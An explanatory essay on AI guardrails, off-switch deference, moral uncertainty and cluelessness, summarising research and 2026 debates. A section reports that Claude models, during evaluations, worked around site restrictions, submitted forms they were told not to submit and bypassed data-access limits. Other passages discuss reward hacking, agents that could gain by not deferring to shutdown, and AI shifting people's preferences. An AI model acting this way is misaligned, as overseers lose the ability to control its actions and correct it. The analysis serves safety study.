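The methods so far build caution into the agent. A separate system could instead check each proposed action and block it if the chance of harm is too high. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) considers a set of theories of the world, one of which is correct. Averaging the theories' estimates of harm can hide the correct theory's estimate if most of the others differ from it.

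Suppose three theories have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the chance that a gate setting will cause a flood is 1, 2 and 40 per cent under each respectively. The weighted average is 5.2 per cent, so a guardrail that blocks anything above 10 per cent would allow the setting. The cautious rule instead uses the highest estimate from any sufficiently plausible theory, meaning one whose probability is at least a share α of the combined probability of itself and all the theories ranked above it. The third theory's share is 0.1, so it counts if α is 0.05, and the guardrail blocks the setting. If α is 0.2, the third theory is excluded, the highest remaining estimate is 2 per cent, and the guardrail allows the setting.

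If α is smaller than δ times the initial probability of the true theory, then with a probability of at least 1 − δ, the true chance of harm will never exceed the highest estimate. As with Cohen and Hutter's agent, the true theory has to be on the list.

The researchers tested the rule in 10,000 rounds of a simulated game with ten levers and up to 25 pulls a round. The agent aimed for high payouts, but a payout above a certain threshold made the machine explode. With α near 0, the guardrail rejected almost every pull, so the agent seldom died and earned little. With α near 1, the guardrail rarely intervened and the agent often died. Intermediate values did about as well as averaging the theories. Even a guardrail given the true theory allowed many deaths when it accepted up to a 10 per cent risk of explosion per pull, because 25 pulls at that risk give a 93 per cent chance of at least one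 explosion. A council that sets a risk limit for each gate movement would therefore also need one for the whole year.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposed a "Scientist AI" that could play this role for much more capable agents. The idea is to use a predictor with no goals of its own, since a guardrail that wanted something might shade its estimates to get it. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, set out the design in more detail. In training, the predictor learns to distinguish "someone claimed X" from "X is true", and developers never reward it for what happens as a result of its answers. The guardrail then blocks an act when:

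ln(odds of harm if the system acts / odds of harm if it abstains) > threshold

If the chance of a flood is 5 per cent when the agent moves the gate and 1 per cent when it does not, the odds are 1 to 19 and 1 to 99, and the left side is about 1.65. We compare the two because leaving a gate alone can also be dangerous.

The paper proves that the chance of training a dangerous predictor is at most C × R. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors among those with a similar training error, and C is the largest factor by which training could increase that share. If R were 1 in a million and C were 100, the chance would be at most 1 in 10,000. The researchers have not measured either number, but they argue that both should be small, because a predictor is dangerous only if it consistently understates harm across many questions, and nothing in its training rewards that.

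Even if they are right, the proof is only about hidden goals. It doesn't cover mistakes caused by too little data or computing power, or show that the data are good enough to reveal the relevant dangers. A predictor trained on the faulty tide gauge could have no hidden goals and still fail to prevent the town from flooding. *AI Safety* (2026) recommends combining the predictor with other checks that are at least partly independent of it.

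LawZero, the non-profit that Bengio founded to build the system, says its formal argument rests on assumptions and has proposed experiments to test them (*An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda*, 2026). In September 2026, Canada and Germany gave it 300 million Canadian dollars, partly for computing infrastructure (BetaKit, *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*). It plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027 (Be Giant, *How to keep AI in check?*). The lever game is still far from being evidence that such a predictor could supervise a capable agent.

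### Whether current agents stop when unsure

Agents built on language models usually have no explicit set of world models to compare, so whether they stop depends largely on their training and the limits developers place on them. In October 2026, Anthropic reported that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites during evaluations and internal use. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* reports that Anthropic described most of the behaviour as persistence, in which a model that could not finish a task as instructed worked around the restriction instead of stopping. Some models submitted real forms, and others got past limits on access to data. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites* that Anthropic said the cases had minimal real-world impact.

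In at least one case, a model told to stop before the final submission of a form submitted it several times because it wrongly expected another confirmation page. In September, Anthropic had also found, in a separate set of cybersecurity incidents, that Claude tended to disregard or misread evidence that it was on the real internet. An agent that planned for the worst plausible model of its situation would treat a site as real until it could rule that out. This rule would also make it abandon some harmless exercises.

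These incidents show that capable agents sometimes carry on when they could stop, but not how often the models stopped when they should have. None of the cases came from customers' use. Anthropic responded by cutting off live internet access for all its internal evaluations, a safeguard that works even if the model doesn't recognise its own uncertainty.

*Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act* (2026) measured how often models commit to an answer that nobody could know. As the researchers supplied more fabricated evidence, the rate among leading models rose from 6.5 to 54.0 per cent. The same evidence had no effect on a model the researchers had trained for the task, which still answered every question in a matched set of answerable ones. At first, that model called a tool instead of declining on 27 of 40 unknowable cases, but further training reduced this to 1. The benchmark is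 small, but the result suggests that developers can train a model to decline without making it refuse everything.

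## Choosing when it is unclear which outcomes are good

Even an agent with a perfect model of the harbour would need to know what the town wants. Suppose the councillors agree on how fast the sea will rise, what each wall will cost, and that the high wall will destroy a salt marsh where birds nest. They may still be unsure whether to build it, because they don't know how much the birds matter compared with the people behind the wall. Not knowing which outcomes are better, even when the facts are settled, is called value uncertainty. Argument and reflection might reduce it, but more tide records won't.

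### Weighing moral theories by their probability

*Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020) describes a doctor, Susan, who has one vial of a drug and two dying patients, a woman named Anne and a chimpanzee named Charlotte. Susan knows exactly what each use of the drug would achieve, but she thinks a chimpanzee's welfare is equally likely to have no moral value or the same value as a person's.

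| | Anne's welfare | Charlotte's welfare | Value if only Anne counts | Value if both count | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All to Anne | 50 | 0 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Split the drug | 49 | 49 | 49 | 98 | 73.5 |
| All to Charlotte | 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 50 |

The last column gives each option's expected choiceworthiness:

EC(A) = Σ P(T) × CW(A, T)

P(T) is the chooser's confidence in moral theory T, and CW(A, T) is the strength of the reasons for act A if T is true. Splitting the drug scores highest, even though it is slightly wrong under both theories. Susan can then be certain that she is not doing the best thing, but each alternative has an even chance of being a grave wrong. The staged sea wall was similar, since it was not the best wall in any single future.

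The main argument for this rule is that people should treat doubts about morality like doubts about facts. Suppose a woman refuses to eat any animal that counts as a person, but is unsure whether chickens do. She may not know whether her doubt is about what chickens can experience or about what makes a creature a person. If the two doubts required different rules, she might have reason to spend a lot of money finding out which doubt she had before deciding whether to eat chicken, which seems absurd.

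People can sensibly assign probabilities to moral claims even if moral truths, unlike the weather, could not have been otherwise. The thousandth digit of π could not have been otherwise either, yet someone who has not worked it out can sensibly pay up to 10 cents for a bet that pays $1 if the digit is 7.

### When theories share no scale

Both of Susan's theories measure welfare in the same units, but many moral theories have no common unit. *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory* (Gustafsson, 2022) gives the example of total utilitarianism, which aims for the largest sum of well-being, and average utilitarianism, which aims for the highest average. In a world of eight billion people, raising the average by one unit takes eight billion extra units of well-being. If a unit of each counts equally, the average view will hardly ever affect a decision, and any other exchange rate looks arbitrary.

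The choice can depend on the exchange rate between the two theories' units of value. Suppose a councillor is 60 per cent confident that only people matter, which would make the high wall better than the staged wall by 1 unit, and 40 per cent confident that birds matter too, which would make it worse by 3 units. If the units are equal, the staged wall is the better choice, because its expected advantage is 1.2 units and the high wall's is 0.6. If a unit on the second theory is worth a quarter of a unit on the first, the staged wall's expected advantage falls to 0.3 and the high wall is the better choice.

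An implausible theory can also determine the result of the calculation if it gives enormous weight to some outcome. A difference of 10,000 units on a theory with a probability of 0.1 per cent outweighs a difference of 10 units on a theory with a probability of 99.9 per cent. A councillor who thinks there is even a tiny chance that killing an insect is as bad as killing a person might therefore have to design the whole flood defence to protect insects.

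MacAskill and colleagues think that comparisons between theories often make sense, and that people can rescale the theories when such comparisons do not. But Newberry and Ord point out in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (2021) that rescaling, like minimax regret, can make the choice depend on options that nobody would take.

### Following one theory or striking a bargain

Another rule, My Favourite Theory, is to act on whichever theory seems most likely to be true. The best argument for it is that it doesn't require comparing how much is at stake under different theories. It also fits the behaviour of many people, who call themselves Kantians or utilitarians and try to live accordingly. But the result depends on how finely theories are divided. Someone who is 90 per cent confident in utilitarianism, split equally among ten versions, and 10 per cent confident in egoism would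 have to act as an egoist, because each version of utilitarianism gets only 9 per cent.

Gustafsson, who used to defend the rule, thinks its supporters can answer that objection but now rejects the rule for another reason. Suppose a woman is equally confident in two theories and is about to read a paper that will raise her confidence in one of them to 60 per cent. She will then face a choice between an act worth 5 on the newly favoured theory and 1 on the other, and an act worth 4 on both. My Favourite Theory tells her to take the first act, whichever theory the paper supports. If either theory is true, there is a 60 per cent chance that the paper will support it, so the plan's expected value on that theory is:

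0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4

Always taking the second act is worth 4. The rule therefore leads her to a plan that is worse on both theories, and we can see this without an exchange rate between them. Gustafsson finds that several other rules that avoid such comparisons have the same problem.

Newberry and Ord develop an alternative that Nick Bostrom first suggested. A person imagines a parliament where each moral theory has delegates in proportion to its probability. The delegates negotiate as though each option's chance of winning will equal its share of the votes, so even a large majority has reason to bargain with a minority. In fact, the option with the most votes wins.

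In their example, Kira is choosing dinner. She is 40 per cent confident that only human welfare matters, 30 per cent that pigs matter but clams do not, 10 per cent that all animals matter, and 20 per cent that eating pork is always wrong. My Favourite Theory selects the pork pie. Clam linguine is the dish most likely to be permissible, at 50 per cent. The parliament would probably settle on lentil curry, which none of the delegates strongly opposes.

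The best argument for the parliament is that it finds compromises between theories without a common scale, and a theory doesn't get more delegates if it implies that every issue is enormously important. Its main weakness is that majority preferences can form a cycle. With three equally likely theories, two thirds of the delegates may prefer A to B, two thirds B to C, and two thirds C to A. Deciding everything at once would avoid this, but people can't plan all their choices in advance.

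*Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining* (Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant, 2025) proposes a market instead. Each moral theory gets a share of the person's money equal to the probability she gives it, and imaginary representatives of the theories can trade with each other. Suppose Jane is 60 per cent confident in a theory on which a dollar for deworming children does five times as much good as a dollar for soup kitchens, and 40 per cent confident in a theory that reverses those values. If a dollar to the less valuable charity counts as one unit of good under each theory, the expected good per dollar is 3.4 units for deworming and 2.6 for soup kitchens. Maximising expected choiceworthiness would therefore have Jane give everything to deworming. Under the market approach, she splits her money 60 to 40 between deworming and soup kitchens, because no trade would benefit both representatives.

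When trade would help both sides, the representatives choose the option a that maximises:

(gain from a on theory 1) × (gain from a on theory 2)

The representatives measure each gain against what would happen without a deal. Suppose one theory favours a fertility charity and the other a contraception charity, and equal gifts to the two would cancel out. If malaria nets also have some value under both theories, the representatives agree to spend everything on nets. Multiplying one theory's values by ten multiplies every product of gains by ten and leaves the choice unchanged, so the method needs no exchange rate between the theories.

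The market rule works best when the resource can be divided. A council can split a conservation budget, but it can't build 60 per cent of a sea wall, so it is less clear what the council should do if the representatives disagree about the wall. The case for expected choiceworthiness is stronger than the case for bargaining when theories measure value in the same unit, as Susan's do. When they don't, bargaining avoids setting an arbitrary exchange rate between them, but it sometimes ignores how much is at stake.

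### When a stated goal leaves something out

Designers of AI systems face value uncertainty too, because they can rarely write down everything they want. The designers of the sluice agent rewarded it for dry streets and free passage for boats. If they never thought of swimmers, an agent that maximises this reward will shut the gate even when a swimmer is in the way. King Midas made the same mistake when he wished for everything he touched to turn to gold. In a computer boat race, an AI player circled to collect points instead of finishing the race.

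Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, have the agent treat its stated goal as evidence of what the designers want. It assumes that designers tend to pick goals that produce good behaviour in the situations they had in mind:

chance of stating goal g if the true goal is w ∝ e^(β × value, judged by w, of the behaviour that g produces in training)

The number β represents how good the agent assumes people are at writing goals. The agent uses Bayes' rule to infer from the stated goal how likely each possible true goal is. If nobody swam near the gate in training, the stated goal would have worked equally well whether or not the designers cared about swimmers. The agent therefore learns what the designers think about boats but stays unsure about swimmers.

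An agent that is uncertain about its goal also has to act on that uncertainty. If it averages the possible goals, it behaves exactly as if it had one fixed goal. In the study, the agent instead chose the path that did best under the least favourable goal it considered plausible.

The experiment used a simulated grid with grass, dirt and a target. The designer's stated goal did not mention lava, which appeared only during testing. Agents that inferred the true goal entered lava less often than agents that took the stated goal literally, even when they had no category for lava. Both kinds of agent did worse when a classifier first sorted every square into a familiar type of terrain. The classifier sometimes labelled lava as the target, which misled the literal agents. The agents that inferred the goal had to reason from the classifier's labels, which made it harder to work out what to be unsure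 about.

The method makes an agent avoid anything new, even something valuable like a pot of gold. It also fails if none of the goals the agent considers is close to the true one. The researchers expected that asking the designer questions would be key to fixing such mistakes.

### Learning what a person wants while acting

In an assistance game, a person and a machine both try to achieve what the person wants, but only the person starts out knowing what that is. While helping, the machine learns this from what the person does. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) gives practical methods for both sides to learn to cooperate. In the long run, the two sides get at least 1 − 1/e (about 63 per cent) of the reward that the best pair of fixed strategies would have achieved. The paper proves that no efficient method can guarantee a larger share unless a widely held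 assumption in computer science is false.

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) uses such a game to study when a machine would let someone switch it off. Suppose the sluice agent is considering opening the gate for a late boat. It thinks there is a 0.6 probability that this is worth +10 to the harbour master and a 0.4 probability that it is worth −10. It can open the gate, shut itself down, or propose opening the gate and let the harbour master decide.

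| Choice | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Act | 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−10) | 2 |
| Shut down | | 0 |
| Defer to a harbour master who knows | 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 | 6 |

Deferring is best because the harbour master will stop the act only when it is bad. The paper proves that deferring to a rational person who knows the act's value is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the machine assigns some probability to the act being good and some to it being bad. The reasoning is the same as in Good's theorem about free evidence.

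If the harbour master makes the wrong decision with probability e, deferring is worth:

0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 + 0.4 × e × (−10) = 6 − 10e

This beats acting only while e is below 0.4. More generally, if the agent's confidence p that the act is good is at least one half, it should defer only while e is below 1 − p. An agent that is 95 per cent sure will defer only to someone who is wrong less than 5 per cent of the time. This is sensible for a driverless car taking a toddler to nursery, because the child shouldn't be able to switch it off. But 1 − p is the agent's own estimate of how often it is wrong, so an overconfident agent will stop deferring too soon.

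Later work further weakens the case for deferring. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) describes a person who knows which operating system a computer runs and an assistant that knows which system a piece of code suits. Because each lacks the other's information, the assistant can sometimes do better by not deferring, even to a perfectly rational person. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) adds that an AI agent may not value learning, or may doubt that it will learn what people prefer. For example, an agent that follows maxmin expected utility will sometimes give up utility to avoid free information.

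*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) finds that if people make mistakes, a machine will keep deferring to them only if it is uncertain about what they want. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) argues that uncertainty is not enough. Non-Archimedean utilities allow one consideration to outrank any amount of another. If obeying a shutdown command outranked every other reward in this way, the sluice agent would obey however confident it was, but it would also obey a shutdown command from a toddler.

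### Whether language models ask

Asking takes up a person's time. In the example, deferring to a reliable harbour master gains 6 − 2 = 4, so the agent should ask only if the harm from interrupting is less than 4. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, applied this rule to language models in four settings, including medical diagnosis and booking flights. The rule did at least as well as the best hand-tuned rules for when to ask, and up to 1.36 utility points better when the penalty for asking was high.

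Without such a rule, models differ widely in how often they ask. *LHAW* (2026) removed necessary information from long tasks and let models ask the user questions. GPT-5.2 asked most often. Gemini 3 Pro asked in only 18 per cent of trials on simulated office work, but it gained more from each question there than any other model did on any benchmark. Asking more often doesn't mean that a model is better at identifying the information it needs.

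Language models also seem too decisive about moral questions. In *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025), people choosing which patient should receive a kidney were sometimes undecided, while language models rarely were. A hospital that relied on such a model might not notice when a case was hard.

### People who are inconsistent, change or disagree

A machine that infers what people want from their behavior needs a model of how they make mistakes. People's errors are often systematic, but the off-switch model assumes that people err mostly when little is at stake, and the lava experiments assume that a designer's errors are random. If residents always underestimate slow floods, a machine that treats their mistakes as random may infer that they don't mind slow floods.

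People's preferences also change, and AI can change them. Suppose the sluice agent learns to maximise residents' ratings. It could earn high ratings by keeping the streets dry or by persuading residents not to mind wet ones. Judging the agent by residents' later preferences would reward the persuasion, but judging it by their present preferences would ignore any change of mind they had good reasons for. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) compares eight definitions of alignment that allow for such changes. Each either permits influence people wouldn't want or makes the AI too cautious.

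Two recent studies found that conversations with AI can change what people say they want. In *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026), a conversation of at most ten minutes with a language model moved people's stated values towards personal concerns by 0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations, compared with reading AI-written material. The shift soon faded, and it may have come partly from the extra time to reflect. Even a brief shift could distort the answers if a council used a chatbot to ask residents what they value. In experiments from *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), people who shared their feelings with an AI were more likely to choose an AI over a person for the next such conversation. They made that choice immediately, so the experiments do not show a lasting change.

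Other preferences seem stable. In *PRISM-X* (2026), 488 of 530 people agreed that their description of how an AI should behave, written about 22 months earlier, still represented their views. Seeing their old answer before responding may have encouraged them to stand by it, but a machine probably doesn't need to treat every preference as temporary. According to *Long-term Measurements* (2026), most methods for training and testing language models go to the other extreme and assume that preferences never change.

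A machine that serves a town has to combine the wishes of people who want different things. Developers often train language models by asking people which of two answers they prefer, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Each comparison records which answer someone prefers but not how strongly. If 60 residents slightly prefer the low wall and 40 would suffer badly without the high one, counting their choices favours the low wall.

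*Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) asks whether this kind of training gives people what they prefer. A 2026 reply, cited in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026), is subtitled "RLHF Is a Decent Utilitarian Aligner". One reason for this optimism is that people with weak preferences tend to answer inconsistently. If the 60 residents chose the low wall only 55 per cent of the time and the other 40 always chose the high one, the high wall would win 67 per cent of the comparisons. This helps only if people answer inconsistently because they care less, but a resident may also do so because both outcomes matter a great deal.

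## Whether anyone can tell which acts improve the far future

Suppose the council decides how much the birds matter and builds the high wall. The wall will go on affecting the world long after it has crumbled. Builders will come to the town, meet people there, and have children who would otherwise never have existed, and those children will have descendants. A councillor who cares equally about everyone the wall affects, whenever they live, may have no adequate reason to think that building it is better than doing nothing, a situation philosophers call cluelessness.

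### Effects that cancel and effects that don't

James Lenman raised the problem in 2000 as an objection to consequentialism, the view that the right act is the one with the best consequences. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Notes on Lenman, "Consequentialism and Cluelessness"* (2009) set out his argument. Many important acts affect which people come to exist, and many trivial acts lead to acts that do. The consequences anyone can foresee are therefore a tiny part of the total. If rightness depends on the total, nobody can tell whether Hitler acted wrongly in starting the Holocaust. But he plainly did, so Lenman concludes that consequentialism is false.

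The usual reply is to judge acts by their expected consequences instead of their actual ones. An online post with the same title as Lenman's article, *Consequentialism and Cluelessness*, argues that saving a child's life still has an expected value of one life saved, however little anyone knows about the child's descendants. Lenman objected that such reasoning relies on the principle of indifference, which tells people to treat possibilities as equally likely when the evidence favours none of them. The principle can give contradictory probabilities. Someone about to see a book taken from a shelf could put the chance that it is red at one half (red or not red) or at one tenth (red or one of nine other colours).

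In *Cluelessness* (2016), Greaves accepts that the general principle fails but thinks a limited version must be right, because medical trials and everyday judgements about coins depend on something like it. Suppose someone stops to help an old woman across the road. This delays other people by a few seconds and so changes which children they conceive, and one of those children's descendants could become a murderous dictator. But for every story in which helping leads to a dictator, there is an equally plausible story in which not helping does. The two possibilities therefore deserve equal probability and add nothing to the expected value of helping. Greaves calls such cases simple cluelessness.

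The unforeseen effects cancel only in expectation. If an act has 10,000 independent effects, each equally likely to add or remove one unit of value, the total will on average be about 80 units from zero, in either direction. Helping the old woman may well turn out to be a disaster, even though nobody has reason to expect one.

Other cases lack this symmetry. Lewis (2023), in *Complex cluelessness as credal fragility*, compares the Against Malaria Foundation, which hands out bed nets, with Make-a-Wish, which grants wishes to seriously ill children. The nets clearly do more good in the short run. But saving children's lives also changes the size of the population, since the children may go on to have families and parents may have fewer children when more survive. There are serious arguments both that a larger population would be good and that it would be bad. Paying for health care from abroad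 might also weaken the pressure on governments to provide it. Greaves calls this complex cluelessness, where there are reasons to expect the unforeseen effects to favour one act, different reasons to expect them to favour the other, and no clear way to weigh those reasons.

A simple formula shows why the difference matters:

expected advantage of act A = d + S × (2p − 1)

Here d is A's foreseeable advantage, S is the size of the unforeseen difference between the acts, and p is the chance that this difference favours A. Suppose d is 10 and S is 1,000. In a simple case, p is exactly 0.5 and the expected advantage is 10. In a complex case, the evidence may allow any p from 0.4 to 0.6, so the expected advantage could be anywhere from −190 to 210. The foreseeable benefit can justify A only if p is above 0.495, and arguments about population are far too imprecise to establish that.

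Greaves is unsure how serious the problem is. People choosing a degree, a job or whether to have children also face opposing reasons with no obvious way to weigh them, yet most decide without feeling paralysed. Donors may therefore be worrying too much, or something else may explain their discomfort. The discussion note *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* argues that Greaves's distinction between simple and complex cases fails and that cluelessness is a bigger problem than she thinks.

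### The unawareness argument

Effective altruists, who try to do as much good as they can with their time and money, have a particular reason to worry about cluelessness. In Andreas Mogensen's *Maximal Cluelessness*, the permissive maximality rule leads to doubts about many of their priorities. Anthony DiGiovanni extended these doubts in a series of essays in 2025, and restated the argument in June 2026. It has three premises:

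1. Normative: to justify preferring act A to act B out of impartial concern for their consequences, people need reason to expect that an ideal version of themselves, able to weigh every possible consequence, would give A the higher expected value.
2. Conceptual: if people understand the consequences too coarsely, they have no such reason. They should not assign each act a single exact expected value, or insist on having a best guess about which is better.
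3. Empirical: people's understanding of the total consequences is that coarse for every pair of acts, partly because there are important possibilities that nobody has thought of.

DiGiovanni concludes that impartial concern for all consequences can't justify preferring any act to any other. Honesty and compassion can still guide people, so this doesn't mean that nothing matters. It also doesn't mean that people should do nothing, because inaction has unknown consequences too.

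DiGiovanni represents coarse understanding with sets of expected values. A person lists the futures they can think of, adds a catch-all for the rest, and breaks each into more detailed versions. They give each version a value, then calculate an act's expected value under every probability distribution that seems reasonable. As under maximality, one act is better than another only if its expected value is higher under every one of these distributions.

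DiGiovanni applies this to research on AI control, which tries to stop AI systems from doing harm even if they have goals their developers did not intend. The table shows how one change in the estimates reverses the result.

| Who or what shapes the long-term future | Change in probability | Value, first estimate | Value, second estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI with its own aims | −2.0 points | 0.7 | 0.7 |
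| Benevolent humans | +1.0 point | 2.0 | 0.2 |
| Malevolent humans | +0.1 points | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| Anything else | +0.9 points | 0 | 0 |
| Expected effect of the research | | +0.0058 | −0.0122 |

With these probabilities, the research does good only if a future under benevolent humans is worth more than 1.42 on this scale. DiGiovanni describes the estimates as wild guesses, so they illustrate the argument but don't prove its empirical premise. Someone with good reason to rule out the lower values could reject that premise.

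### Familiar replies

William MacAskill and others reply that unforeseen harms and benefits cancel in expectation. This works for the old woman crossing the road, but DiGiovanni denies that it works for possibilities people haven't thought of. People who discover an unexpected harm from a project should revise their view of the harms and benefits still undiscovered, but it's unclear by how much. The possibilities that occur to people also depend on what interests them and whom they talk to. They could correct for this bias if they knew its direction, so DiGiovanni's argument works only if the evidence about its direction conflicts.

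Other critics say that people must be able to compare their options because they have to choose one. But having to choose doesn't give anyone a reason to think that the chosen act has better consequences. A related reply is that people lose nothing by acting on their best guess, because if DiGiovanni is right, no other act is better. This overlooks other kinds of reasons, such as promises. Suppose a donor's best guess favours breaking a promise to fund a project. If DiGiovanni is right, impartial concern can't support the project, so the donor should keep the promise rather than act on the best guess.

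Lewis defends best guesses by pointing out that forecasters do better than chance on hard geopolitical questions, and that judging which acts do more good seems to require similar thinking. DiGiovanni answers that nobody has checked any guess about total consequences. Forecasts have hardly been tested over a few decades, let alone a few thousand years. Being right more often than not may also not be enough if the mistakes are larger than the successes. A donor who is right 55 per cent of the time, and does one unit of good when right and two units of harm when wrong, does harm on average.

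Greaves and MacAskill argued in 2025 that unawareness is no greater a threat to expected value than ordinary uncertainty, because in both cases people lack information but can still make trade-offs. DiGiovanni replies that someone facing ordinary uncertainty can say exactly which outcomes they are trading off, while a description like "humans shape the future" covers outcomes of very different value. This seems to be a difference of degree, because no description of an outcome is complete. "The harbour floods" also covers many possible floods. The council can still choose a wall because the details of the flood rarely change which wall is best for the town, but the details of the far future may change which act is best.

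### What the critics added in 2026

In August, EA Forum's *Cluelessness Critiques Week* (2026) invited people to attack DiGiovanni's argument. Aldred and Tremlett (2026) report in *Results* that the competition received 76 essays. The judges, DiGiovanni, Mogensen and Jesse Clifton, withheld a prize of up to $50,000 because no essay had significantly changed their minds. This is weak evidence that the critics failed, since DiGiovanni was judging attacks on an argument DiGiovanni had written.

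Elliott Thornley, who won the first prize of $2,500, imagines a claim X about which people know so little that they could reasonably put its probability below 1 per cent or above 99 per cent.

| Option | Lives saved if X is true | Lives saved if X is false |
|---|---|---|
| Bet on X | 100 | 0 |
| Bet against X | 0 | 100 |
| Sure option | 1 | 1 |
| Toss a coin to choose a bet | 50 on average | 50 on average |

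Neither bet beats the sure option at every probability of X, so DiGiovanni's test doesn't justify preferring either bet to it. But tossing a coin to choose between the bets saves 50 lives on average, whatever the probability of X, so the test justifies preferring the coin toss to the sure option.

More generally, if an act isn't best under any reasonable probability distribution, some random mixture of other acts does better under every such distribution. Thornley thinks giving exactly $5 to Make-a-Wish is an act of this kind, because no amount of reflection could show it to be better than both giving $4.99 and giving $5.01. Thornley advises choosing an act that is the single best under at least one reasonable distribution.

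The charity example is less convincing than the bets, because reflection might show that all three gifts are equally good, in which case $5 could still be joint best. Clifton also doubts that people can identify the acts that pass Thornley's test, and points out that passing is only weak support for an act. For example, staying at a relatively responsible AI company could be best under one distribution and terrible under another that favours leaving to campaign for a pause. Thornley's argument seems to refute the claim that no preference is ever justified, provided that people may choose at random, but it is much less helpful to a donor choosing between two charities.

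The coin toss also illustrates Caspar Hare and Christian Tarsney's objection that incomparability conflicts with plausible principles of deference. It seems reasonable to defer to what one will think after learning more. But someone who prefers the coin toss to the sure option knows that this preference will disappear once the coin lands, because neither bet is better than the sure option. A person with a single probability for X doesn't have this problem. DiGiovanni responds that principles of deference don't determine which act has better expected consequences. That is a good answer to anyone who hopes to use them to pick a charity, but the conflict still counts against the theory. Clifton also dislikes the conflict but has no solution to it.

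Magnus Vinding (2026), in *Defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification*, which shared second prize, attacks maximality directly. Suppose an act might prevent many people from being tortured for life, but under one of the reasonable distributions its expected effect is to add a nanosecond of torture. Maximality doesn't favour the act over doing nothing, however much good it does under all the others. Vinding would let one act be better than another to a degree. When an act's range of expected values includes zero, one possible score for comparing it with doing nothing is:

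score = (lowest value + highest value) / (highest value − lowest value)

The score runs from −1 to 1. An act whose value ranges from −1 to 100 scores 0.98, while the earlier range of −190 to 210 scores only 0.05. DiGiovanni objects that the ends of the range are themselves too vague. If the lowest value were −230 instead of −190, the second score would be about −0.05, and doing nothing would look slightly better. Vinding accepts that scores near zero give little guidance, but thinks some real choices would score well above or below zero. His proposal is most useful when the reasons clearly favor one option, and DiGiovanni denies that they ever do when all consequences are counted.

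### Simulating clueless agents

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 wrote one of the entries, *The Learning Trap* (dan.pandori, 2026), including its simulations. dan.pandori chose the line of argument and reproduced the results before posting it. The essay did not win and was not among the seven other essays on the judges' shortlist.

In the first simulation, agents could repeatedly try ten projects, about half of them harmful, or take a safe option worth zero. After each attempt, they received a noisy measurement of the project's value. Over 500 steps, an agent with precise probabilities collected about 661 units on average. An agent that had a set of priors and picked at random among the options it couldn't rank collected about 670, not significantly more. Another agent with the same priors took the safe option unless a project was clearly better. It never tried a project in 300 runs, so it learned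 nothing and scored zero.

The result shows that being unable to rank options need not lead to bad outcomes if people try them and learn. But DiGiovanni had not recommended the safe option, and the agents received measurements of something donors never observe. In a second simulation without this feedback, agents that acted on a best guess did no better than a coin toss, which dan.pandori takes as a concession to DiGiovanni. That simulation was designed so that guesses were unrelated to the truth, so its result doesn't count against Lewis, who thinks real guesses contain some information.

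The last simulation compared staying in a familiar field, worth 1 unit a step, with exploring an unfamiliar one. With probability p, the new field was worth 2 units a step. Otherwise the agent suffered a single loss of 50 units and went back. Exploring was better if p was above 84 per cent with 10 steps left, 34 per cent with 100, and 9 per cent with 500. An agent that knew only that p was between 15 and 90 per cent should therefore explore if it had 500 steps left, even under maximality.

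This is a good reason to judge whole plans as well as single acts, but it depends on one visit revealing everything that matters. DiGiovanni points out that people who explore a real field may learn a lot and still miss the consideration that would reverse their conclusion. They also don't know how much time they have, and exploring could do lasting harm before they learn enough to benefit.

### Setting aside the unknown effects

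Even if DiGiovanni is right about total consequences, people might base their choices on the consequences they aren't clueless about. Clifton and others have developed this idea into a family of rules called bracketing. With the bed nets, a donor would count the benefit to the children who sleep under them and set aside the effects on population.

The rules differ in what they set aside. Suppose a new pump would cost Ann 1 unit. It would also help one of her two neighbours and harm the other. Which one it helps depends on the wind, and nobody has any idea how likely each wind is.

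| | East wind | West wind | Range of expected values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Ben | +10 | −5 | −5 to +10 |
| Cara | −5 | +10 | −5 to +10 |
| Everyone | +4 | +4 | +4 |

Bottom-up bracketing means assessing the effect on each person separately. The effect is clear only for Ann, so the verdict is to reject the pump. Top-down bracketing means finding the largest group for which the overall effect is clear. That group is everyone, so the verdict is to accept the pump.

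An entrant using the name "Impartial Partially" shared second prize for defending the bottom-up rule, arguing that reasons to help come from particular people and not from a total. A drawback of the rule is that the council in the example would turn down a certain overall gain because it can't say which neighbour will receive it.

Bracketing also depends on how people divide up the world. Mogensen notes that if people name whoever would have a particular level of welfare under one act, the other act can become certain to be worse for the person with that name. DiGiovanni, who found the essay partly persuasive, thinks moments in people's lives may be better units than whole lives. DiGiovanni also doubts that bracketing would settle many real choices. Bed nets seem good for some people in the far future and bad for others, so a donor would still have to weigh the two groups. Tremlett (2026)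 reports in *Announcing Cluelessness Critiques Competition* that one judge wanted any constructive proposal to explain why people should save two drowning children instead of one without reintroducing cluelessness. Bracketing can explain this if the rescue's later effects stay outside the calculation, but its critics doubt that they do.

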